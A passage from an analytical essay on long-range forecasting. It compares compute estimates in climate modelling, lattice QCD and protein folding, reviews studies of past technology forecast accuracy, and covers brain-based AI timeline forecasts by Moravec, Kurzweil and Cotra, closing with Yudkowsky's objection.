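CliMA's summary proposed ways to make progress without waiting for the 2060s. A large-eddy simulation can resolve low clouds in a small area, such as a single cell of a global climate model. Researchers could place these simulations inside some of the model's cells, or use them to find better rules for all the cells. They could also use machine learning to fit the rules to satellite observations.

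*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast predicts the next ten days in under a minute on one chip, and did better than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. It saves most of its computation by moving forward six hours at a time, whereas a conventional model has to take steps of minutes because it calculates how air moves from cell to cell.

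The training data still depended on conventional simulation, because the weather record came from a physics-based model that combined scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable record of a world 3°C warmer, so a network trained only on past weather may predict future climate poorly. NeuralGCM, from Kochkov and colleagues in 2024, is a compromise that calculates large air movements from physical equations and learns the effects of smaller ones.

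Climate scientists have also narrowed the uncertainty about long-term warming without a global simulation that resolves clouds. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C in the long run. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, based on observations, past climates and a better understanding of clouds. The 2017 forecast may therefore be right about when computers could run the simulation, even though some of what people wanted to learn from it was known much sooner.

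### The strong nuclear force on a lattice

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists have known its equations since the 1970s but can't solve them by hand for something like a proton. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson proposed replacing continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice. A computer samples many random configurations of the force field on the lattice, and physicists average over them to calculate quantities such as the mass of a proton.

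Physicists can also work out from the theory how much detail they need. The lattice must be a few times wider than a proton, so perhaps 3 femtometres (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres), with points at most about 0.1 femtometres apart. Physicists can repeat the calculation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing. The simulated quarks should also be as light as real ones, and this turned out to take the most computation.

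At a conference in 1989, Wilson compared lattice QCD with quantum chemistry, where accurate results had taken decades of work. He warned that lattice QCD might need 10^8 times more computing power, as well as "spectacular algorithmic advances", before it could usefully be compared with experiments. The fastest machines that physicists had built for the purpose could do roughly 10^10 operations per second, so this implied roughly 10^18 FLOPS, which no supercomputer officially reached until 2022. Wilson gave no probabilities and didn't separate the hardware requirement from the algorithmic one.

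For years, physicists saved computation by leaving out the pairs of quarks and antiquarks that constantly appear and disappear around a particle. In 2000, the Japanese CP-PACS collaboration had enough computing power to reduce the other errors, and showed that this approximation gave particle masses that were wrong by up to about 10%. A faster computer could not remove that error, because it came from leaving out the pairs.

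### The Berlin Wall

Including these quark pairs made calculations far more expensive. At the field's annual conference in Berlin in 2001, Akira Ukawa presented a formula for the cost, based on what the CP-PACS and JLQCD collaborations had measured in their own runs. With small differences in rounding, it was

C = 2.8 × (N/1000) × (0.6/r)^6 × (L/3)^5 × (0.1/a)^7

C is the computation required, in teraflops-years, where one teraflops-year is the work a computer running at 10^12 FLOPS does in a year. N is the number of configurations, L is the width of the lattice and a is its spacing, both in femtometres. The ratio r is the mass of the pion divided by the mass of the rho meson, and it falls as the simulated quarks get lighter.

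Typical lattice QCD simulations had a ratio of pion mass to rho mass of about 0.6 or more, but the real value is 0.18. Going from 0.6 to 0.18 would multiply the computation required by about 1,400, to nearly 4,000 teraflops-years for 1,000 configurations. The fastest computer of 2001, at about 7 teraflops, would have needed more than 500 years. Halving the lattice spacing would have multiplied the computation by another 128. On a graph, the required computation rose so steeply as the quarks got lighter that physicists called it the Berlin Wall.

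Better algorithms removed this barrier within about five years. The slowest part of the calculation was solving a huge set of equations for the quarks' effect on the force field, which gets harder as the quarks get lighter. Martin Hasenbusch showed in 2001 that this effect could be split into parts. Urbach, Jansen and colleagues showed in 2005 that a program could update the part needing the most computation less often, because it had the smallest effect. Martin Lüscher achieved a similar reduction in computing time by dividing the lattice into blocks.

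By 2006, Del Debbio, Giusti and colleagues had found that the computation required grew roughly in inverse proportion to the quark mass, rather than roughly as its inverse cube, as in Ukawa's formula. The quark mass is about proportional to r², so lowering r from 0.6 to 0.18 means making the quarks about 11 times lighter. That now took about 11 times as much computation, instead of 1,400 times as much.

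In *Ab Initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (2008), Dürr and colleagues calculated the masses of the proton and similar particles to within a few percent of the experimental values. Their simulated quarks were slightly too heavy, so they extrapolated to realistic quark masses, but within about two years several groups were simulating quarks with those masses directly. They used computers that ran at around 10^14 FLOPS, about 10,000 times faster than those of 1989. Wilson was right that the field would need better algorithms, but his hardware estimate was too high by about four orders of magnitude.

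Other physicists had reached this point earlier with a different method. Davies and colleagues (2004), in *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment*, reported that nine quantities agreed with experiment to within about 3%. The Berlin Wall described only the computation required by the method behind Ukawa's formula. Davies and colleagues represented quarks on the lattice in a way that required much less, but some physicists disputed whether it was mathematically sound.

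### Simulating how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In December 1999, IBM announced a $100 million, five-year project to build Blue Gene, a computer that would run at 10^15 FLOPS and simulate protein folding atom by atom.

Allen and colleagues at IBM set out the arithmetic in *Blue Gene: A vision for protein science using a petaflop supercomputer* (2001). They assumed a small protein in water, about 32,000 atoms in all, that takes 100 microseconds to fold. A program must calculate the forces on the atoms every femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), which makes 10^11 steps. They allowed for 10^9 pairs of atoms at each step and 1,000 instructions per pair:

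10^11 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^23 instructions

At 10^15 per second, the simulation would take 10^8 seconds, or about three years.

Like the estimates based on counts of neurons and synapses, this calculation multiplies parts by operations and updates, but biochemists were much surer of the factors. They knew the number of atoms, and the fast vibrations of chemical bonds set the time step. However, the formulas for the forces between atoms were approximations fitted to experiments and quantum calculations, so a simulated protein might fold into the wrong shape. Folding times also vary from a few microseconds to seconds or longer, and a protein that took one second would need 10,000 times as much computation as IBM's example.

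The machine came later than planned. The first version, Blue Gene/L, reached 2.8 × 10^14 FLOPS in 2005, and the first computer to pass 10^15 was Roadrunner in 2008. By then a private laboratory, D. E. Shaw Research, had built Anton, a computer with chips designed to calculate the forces between atoms. For a system of about 24,000 atoms, Anton could simulate roughly 16 microseconds a day, so IBM's 100 microseconds would take about a week.

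Part of the difference comes from how IBM counted pairs. Its figure of a billion is roughly the square of 32,000, the number of atoms, so it includes every atom's effect on every other. But the forces between distant atoms vary smoothly, so a program can calculate them together on a coarse grid. If it handles only pairs within a billionth of a metre individually, about 7 million remain, around 150 times fewer. Scale separation in the forces therefore reduced the computing requirement while keeping every atom in the model.

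In 2010, Shaw and colleagues used Anton to watch a small protein fold and unfold repeatedly. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) simulated 12 proteins that fold unusually fast, and most of them folded into shapes close to those found in experiments. These results are good evidence that the approximate forces were accurate enough for such proteins. Researchers still can't simulate the folding of most large, slow-folding proteins.

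### AlphaFold and the shape without the process

Many biologists were more interested in the final shapes of proteins than in how they fold. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, learned to predict these shapes from their amino acid sequences. In a blind competition in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom. Jumper and colleagues described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

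AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating the atoms moving into place. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and it uses the sequences of related proteins as clues to which parts of the chain lie close together. Jumper and colleagues trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at top speed, the cores could have performed about 7 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than a tenth of what IBM had allowed for simulating one small protein once.

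IBM's estimate could not have predicted this, because it was for the computing power needed to do a different task. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, AlphaFold simulates folding but does not emulate it. Researchers who want to know which path a protein takes, or why it sometimes misfolds, still need a supercomputer like Anton.

### Comparing the four fields

| Field | Forecast | What was known about the required detail | Treatment of uncertainty | Outcome |
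|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamics | Large eddies over an airliner in 2045, all eddies in 2080 | Size of the smallest eddies known; adequacy of coarser models unclear | A date for each method; readers could change the growth rate | Hardware for large eddies arrived about 20 years early; all eddies still out of reach |
| Climate | Low clouds not resolved globally before the 2060s | Size of the air movements known, roughly | Optimistic hardware growth, to support a not-before claim | Not yet due; slower growth suggests later; other methods reduced the uncertainty about warming |
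| Lattice QCD | 10^8 times more computing power and better algorithms (1989); a steep cost law (2001) | Known from theory, with errors that physicists could measure | None in 1989; a formula fitted to real runs in 2001 | Accurate masses by 2008 with about 10^4 times more computing power |
| Protein folding | Three years at 10^15 FLOPS for one small protein | Atoms and time step known; folding time varies widely | One worked example | Anton needed about a week; AlphaFold predicted shapes without simulating folding |

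Knowing the equations did improve these forecasts in one respect, by giving each field a level of detail that was certainly fine enough and whose computing requirements could be estimated. Revisions changed the grid estimates in aerodynamics by a factor of about 13 at most, which is eight years at Spalart's growth rate. For a brain, no level of detail coarser than the molecular level is certain to be fine enough.

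But the equations didn't show how coarse a model could be and still be accurate. Spalart's dates for different methods are up to 90 years apart, and engineers are still learning which flows each method can handle. Physicists learned that leaving out quark pairs was a mistake only by running the calculation accurately enough to see the error. Brain modellers would need similar tests to learn what they could leave out, even if they had a perfect theory of molecules.

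A formula fitted to measured computing requirements is also less reliable than it seems. Ukawa's formula was based on actual runs of the right equations, so it was better founded than any estimate for a human brain, but its exponent for the quark mass held for only about five years. Like the brain estimates, such a formula gives a sufficient amount of computation rather than a minimum. It therefore can't support a claim that a simulation will be impossible before a given date unless there is also reason to think that no better program exists.

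New methods brought some simulations forward about as much as faster hardware did, and others far more. In lattice QCD, better algorithms cut the computation needed to simulate realistic quarks by a factor of over 100 between 2001 and 2006. The gain from hardware was similar, with the fastest supercomputer becoming about 150 times faster between 2001 and 2008. AlphaFold and GraphCast saved much more computation because they skipped most of the original calculation.

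Only the first kind of saving clearly applies to whole brain emulation. The lattice algorithms and the shortcut for distant atoms solved the same equations with less computation, so they still reproduced the underlying causes. AlphaFold and GraphCast reproduced the results without simulating most of the causes, and a brain model built that way would no longer be an emulation. They also had to learn from large collections of correct answers, such as decades of weather records. A brain model of this kind would need many scans matched with recordings from the same individuals, which nobody has.

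In both cases of the first kind, the saving was about two orders of magnitude. At the rates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, that would bring an emulation forward by 8 to 13 years. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the roadmap's assumption of no improvement in algorithms was cautious.

The four fields are famous partly because something surprising happened, so they aren't a random sample of simulation forecasts and shouldn't be used to calculate a success rate. Physicists still talk about the Berlin Wall because it was overcome, and AlphaFold's success drew attention back to the older plan to simulate folding. Fields where the computing required stayed high and no shortcut appeared are discussed less. All four fields also began with known equations, so they probably make forecasting look easier than it is for brains.

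## What studies of past technology forecasts found

Several researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of old forecasts and checked how many came true. This gives an estimate of how often long-range forecasts succeed, which a few famous cases from the simulation sciences can't provide. The success rates they found for long-range technology forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined success differently.

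### What counted as success

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated the list.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about the year 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, with partial credit for statements that were partly right.

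*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. A forecast could miss the date of the event by at most 30% of the time it looked ahead, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of at least ten years, including some about population, the economy and energy.

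| Study | Forecasts checked | Counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Good and timely by 2000 | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | A working system by 2020 | 76% on average; 87% for information technologies, 65% for physical ones |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead; 14% beyond that |
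| Mullins | 435, made 1964–2000 | Within 30% of the horizon | 35%; 37% for the 128 technology forecasts |

Kott and Perconti's 76% is much easier to reach than Fye and colleagues' 14%. One of the statements in Kott and Perconti's study was that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield, a safe forecast in the late 1990s. Kott and Perconti also counted a technology that arrived 15 years early as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

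Mullins found a much higher success rate for long-range technology forecasts than Fye and colleagues did, and the scoring rule doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Open Philanthropy, which commissioned her study, selected the documents partly for their analytical rigour.

The 30% rule is also more lenient towards fast trends. A 30-year forecast can be wrong by nine years and still count as successful. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, it grows by a factor of about 60 in nine years, so a forecaster could misjudge the power needed by that much and still succeed. For a quantity that grows 2% a year, an error of just 20% would shift the forecast date by nine years. This may be part of the reason Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers more accurate than most others, a result their data did not explain.

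### Method and horizon

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over short horizons than long ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up from 2012, in which Mullins checked 1,055 forecasts and again found both effects.

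Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If so, a forecaster could ask neuroscientists what an emulation needs and use the hardware trend to predict when computers will provide it. But Mullins's 2018 data are evidence against the claim about experts. In her main analysis, only 33% of expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 67% of those based on quantitative trends.

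Neither result is a fair test of experts. Almost all the expert forecasts in Mullins's 2018 sample came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study by Gordon and Helmer. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% to 68%. The differences between methods could therefore come from the documents' subjects or the forecasters' skill.

Mullins found that the horizon had no significant effect on the success of long-range forecasts. About a third succeeded at horizons of 10 years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years. The rule for judging success allows larger errors at longer horizons, so we would expect a constant success rate if errors in years grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

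Her evidence does not show that expert forecasts beat an uninformed guess, although she concludes that every method did. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, and she estimated that guessing would succeed 21% of the time. She counted expert forecasts as better because her test did not show that they were worse. The evidence that scenarios (31%), models (38%) and quantitative trends (49%) beat guessing is much stronger, if one accepts her estimate.

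She also concludes that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But she could measure the error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in her main analysis whose events had happened. The comparison therefore leaves out the rest, many of which were presumably too optimistic. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted, on average, which makes the experts look cautious even though two-thirds of their forecasts had not come true.

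### Errors in the trend and errors in the requirement

None of the four studies separates errors in projecting the trend from errors in estimating what the technology would need. The researchers scored whether the predicted events happened, and in two studies also when they happened, but they did not score the assumptions behind the predicted dates.

Kott and Perconti removed some conditions from the forecasts they scored. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided that some line of research progressed far enough, they scored it as a plain forecast that the technology would be available by then. Doing the same to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would remove the condition that a certain level of modelling detail is enough.

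A success rate can't show whether forecasts failed because of the trend or the requirement. If a forecast succeeds only when both are right, and errors in the two are independent, a success rate of 36% could mean that trends are right 90% of the time and requirements 40%, or the reverse, or that both are right 60% of the time.

One can sometimes work out the cause for an individual forecast from what happened later. The table gives such causes for two forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's list, two from Mullins's documents, and two from Kott and Perconti's appendix.

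| Forecast | What happened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way pocket phones by 2000 (1967) | Common by the 1990s | Trend and requirement both right; engineers already ran car phones and knew what they had to shrink |
| Automated grocery and department stores by 2000 (1967) | Feasible, but few people wanted them | Error in neither |
| Carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000 (1972) | About 370 in 2000; reached 380 around 2005 | Trend slightly too fast; no requirement involved |
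| Reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 (1964) | Good a few days ahead by the 1980s, poor ten days ahead | Impossible to say, because "reliable" sets no requirement |
| An electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020 (1991) | The US Navy fired a powerful test gun in 2010 but stopped development in 2021 | Mostly requirement; a usable gun also needs a durable barrel and a compact power supply |
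| Networks unable to carry images on the battlefield in 2020 (about 1999) | US ground troops were watching live drone video by the mid-2000s | Trend too slow, or requirement too high because compression improved |

These examples illustrate different kinds of error but can't show how common each kind is. Even with hindsight, the cause is unclear for two of the six. The carbon dioxide forecast would count as a success under the 30% rule, but it isn't evidence of how well people estimate requirements. The same is true of many other forecasts in Mullins's sample, more than half of which concern population or the economy.

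The forecast of automated stores is an example of a third kind of error. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) points out that the stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. A hardware forecast for brain emulation likewise assumes that somebody will want to pay for an emulation and that governments will allow it.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded, for seven reasons, that it was difficult to learn much from it.

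Vague wording can make a forecast hard to check. Gordon and Helmer predicted in 1964 that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This could mean one vaccine against everything, or widely available vaccines against several common diseases. A forecast of the first brain emulation would be similarly hard to check unless the forecaster had said which behaviour the model must reproduce, and how accurately.

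Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collected the right data. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that year.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so it is hard to tell how overconfident they were. A 50% success rate is what we should expect from forecasts made with 50% confidence, but it would show overconfidence in forecasts made with 90%. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations they forecast "very likely", so a success rate below 50% suggests they were overconfident, but we can't measure by how much without knowing what probability they meant.

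Success rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. A forecaster can achieve a high rate by predicting only easy things, and researchers seldom know how well a simple rule would have done on the same questions. Fye and colleagues' study and Mullins's both used random guesses as a baseline, but Muehlhauser doesn't find this convincing in either case.

His other reasons are that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, that few studies can show what caused the differences in accuracy, and that old forecasts may differ from those people need now. More rigorous forecasting tournaments mostly cover short periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, were about events one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, partly because she treated every forecast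 as a prediction of when something would first happen.

Another problem, though not one of Muehlhauser's seven reasons, is that trends that last are more likely to be remembered. He does complain that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few examples chosen because they look impressive or foolish in hindsight. Moore's law is the usual example of successful extrapolation, and it is famous because it lasted. Kay notes that someone who extrapolated the progress of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception.

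Some trends that later failed had also looked reliable. A 1967 forecast in Mullins's sample predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The forecast must refer to nuclear power, because the starting figure is too small for total capacity. In 2000 the European Union had about a third of the predicted nuclear capacity, even though it had more than twice as many members as the Community had in 1967.

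Anyone who claims that extrapolation has a good record should count every trend that looked as promising at the time as the successful ones did. Statistical tests of cost trends, such as Farmer and Lafond's, come closer to doing this because they apply the same rule to every technology in a dataset, but they test only the trend itself.

### Dated predictions of artificial intelligence

Human-level artificial intelligence is a closer comparison for brain emulation than most technologies in these studies, because forecasters didn't know what it would require. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive, from a collection going back to 1950. They could not calculate a success rate because most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so they looked for patterns in the predictions instead.

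More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. If forecasters had been measuring progress towards a fixed goal, later predictions should have had shorter waits. The pattern suggests that many forecasters chose a date near enough to be interesting but too distant to be checked soon, though people in different decades could also have had good reasons for similar estimates.

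Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to an error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. They had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, taking it to show who was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, researchers working on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. That could reflect better knowledge, but people who expect success soon are also more likely to choose that work. The error doesn't affect the clustering at 15 to 25 years, which didn't depend on who counted as an expert.

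Studies of past technology forecasts found that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, but badly when it depends on new insights. Growth in computing power is mostly the first kind of progress. Finding out how much detail a brain model needs may be the second.

The advice from studies of past forecasts is to break a prediction into assumptions that people can test separately, long before its date. A forecaster who predicts only "human brain emulation by 2050" has no such early check. The forecaster could also state the expected price of computing in five years and the coarsest model expected to reproduce a fly's learning. If one of these assumptions failed, the forecaster would know which part of the forecast to revise.

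### What base rate a forecaster can use

The 14% from Fye and colleagues and the 37% from Mullins's technology forecasts are the most relevant figures for a forecast that a technology will arrive around a particular date. Someone who predicted in 2026 that emulation would arrive in 2050 could start with a 14% to 37% probability that it will arrive between 2043 and 2057. This range is only a rough guide, because both samples mix technologies whose requirements were well understood with ones whose requirements weren't.

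Uncertainty about the level of detail is a reason to give a forecast a lower chance of success. In 2008 a forecaster could have taken the roadmap's faster trend and chosen its date for compartment models, 2033. Under the 30% rule, that forecast would succeed with any arrival date from mid-2025 to mid-2040. The roadmap's dates for spiking neurons (2019) and metabolites (2044) fall outside that window. Even if the hardware trend were exactly right and hardware were the last requirement to be met, the forecast would succeed only if compartment models turned out to be the level needed. Its chance of success could therefore be no higher than the probability that compartment models are the right level.

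Albright's study found a success rate of about 80% for forecasts about computers and communication, and Kott and Perconti's found 87% for information technologies. These rates suggest that people who forecast fast-improving technologies often name things that soon become possible. But neither study tested whether forecasters could estimate an unknown requirement, so the rates are not suitable starting points for forecasts that depend on one.

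There is no usable base rate for the sufficiency claim or the not-before claim. A failed arrival forecast doesn't show whether hardware was sufficient, because something else may have been missing. Not-before claims are rare in these collections. Kott and Perconti's list contains only a handful of forecasts that something would not be available by 2020. They note that they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which are the cases where a not-before claim would have been most likely to fail.

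## Forecasting artificial intelligence from brain estimates and from measured performance

Forecasters can also use estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when machines will become intelligent, even if those machines do not copy a brain. They reason that the brain shows how much computation intelligence takes, so machines should become intelligent at around the time computers match the brain's power. This forecast needs no brain scans, but it has an additional unknown, the algorithm. An emulation would take its algorithm from the brain, whereas somebody has to discover one for artificial intelligence, and the computing requirement depends on which one they find.

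In the early 1970s, AI researchers disagreed about whether they lacked hardware or ideas. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his adviser John McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was working on simple computer vision and found that a mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. He decided that hardware was the obstacle and began to estimate when it would be good enough.

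### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

The table shows how Moravec's forecast changed, by his own account.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Kind of machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988, in *Mind Children* | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
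| 1998, in *Robot* | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date moved from ten years away to more than thirty mainly because Moravec cut the budget more than a millionfold, while raising his requirement only a hundredfold. As late as 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought engineers could close the gap, then a factor of a million, within ten years.

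Each forecast used a single figure for the computing power needed to match the brain. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec switched from neuron counts to volumes when scaling his retina estimate up to the whole brain, which raised the requirement tenfold. The forecast date hardly moved, because computers had begun to get cheaper more quickly, which happened to offset the increase.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. At Epoch AI's prices for late 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly what he said in 1998 a mind would require, and about five years earlier than he forecast. But no $1,000 computer can do everything a person can. The most capable AI systems learn on machines with 100,000 or more chips, about a million times as powerful as he thought a mind needed. His estimate covered running a mind but left out the computation needed to train one.

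Moravec expected intelligence to follow hardware because of a pattern he saw in the history of AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Robin Hanson asked him whether he meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to anybody. Hanson pointed out that if he meant the typical one, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

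The choice of computer makes a large difference to the forecast date. According to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of matching the brain, while the workstations that robotics researchers used were a million times too slow.

Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the emulation roadmap, put the requirement between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). This range implied that sufficient hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2024. He discussed separately how to create the software.

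Ray Kurzweil's dates moved much less than Moravec's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020, and expected human-level AI by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the requirement to 10^16 but kept the 2029 date, which he repeated in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, his date for the "singularity", 2045, would slip by only eight years, and that if it were a billion times too low, the delay would be only about 21 years. Each tenfold error would add less than three years because he expected growth in computing to keep accelerating. At the rates researchers have measured for GPUs, a thousandfold error would delay the date by 17 to 26 years.

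In late 2025, 10^16 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $110,000, so his hardware forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 100. Human-level AI might still arrive by 2029, but that would only weakly support his calculation, because its predicted price of computing was so far off.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast the computation needed for training instead. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), estimates when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said this would mean the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Such a forecast expresses the requirement as a total number of FLOP rather than a speed.

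Nobody knew how much training such a system would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOPS would perform 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She expected an artificial system to learn less efficiently than a brain, since human inventions usually compare badly with their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that existing programs, such as the StarCraft player AlphaStar, had already used enough computation.

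The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Her total implies a few thousand operations per second per animal.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain. The training computation C is then

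C = F × H × D

F is the computation the network performs to process as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of training examples, which Cotra took from measurements of how much data networks of different sizes need. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This is about a second for guessing the next word in a text, but it might be months for learning to plan a research project. Cotra had no measurement of H, so she let it range from one second to a billion seconds and named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

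The genome anchor also assumes a brain's computing speed, but with a horizon of years and only as many parameters as there are bytes in human DNA.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
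| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements, as Sandberg's weights on levels of detail were his. Her medians cover 13 orders of magnitude.

She then estimated how much computation a project could afford. She projected that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

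Before any of the limits apply, these rates multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. The price trend alone would take 8.3 years to produce a tenfold increase. Including spending and algorithms therefore reduces the time between reaching the lowest and highest anchors from 108 years to 33. It also makes the forecast depend on two trends with much shorter records than the price of computing.

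The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because regulation or other obstacles might intervene, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then.

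### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of it by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The main reason was that Cotra now required less of the AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined an AI able to do almost anything a remote worker can do, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also no longer thought the first such system would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, which made short horizons more plausible.

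She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in her model, correcting this error brings the date forward by only about two and a half years. Her median moved by ten years, so most of the change had other causes.

One discovery, however, implied a later date. Cotra's model took the size of the network from the brain and calculated how much data a network of that size needs. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that AI companies had been training networks that were too large on too little data. This meant that a brain-sized network would need more data than Cotra had assumed. The finding delays AI in her model only because the network has to be as big as a brain. A better training method would not normally cause a delay, since anybody could keep using the old one.

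### Yudkowsky's objection

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. He wrote the essay as an invented argument between himself, Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the available computing power has a graph that anyone can extend. The brain's figure is how much computing power one design uses. Evolution arrived at that design by very different methods, and the figure doesn't constrain how much another design needs.

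Yudkowsky thinks that comparing the total computation of brains and AI systems is as uninformative as comparing their total energy use, because they differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

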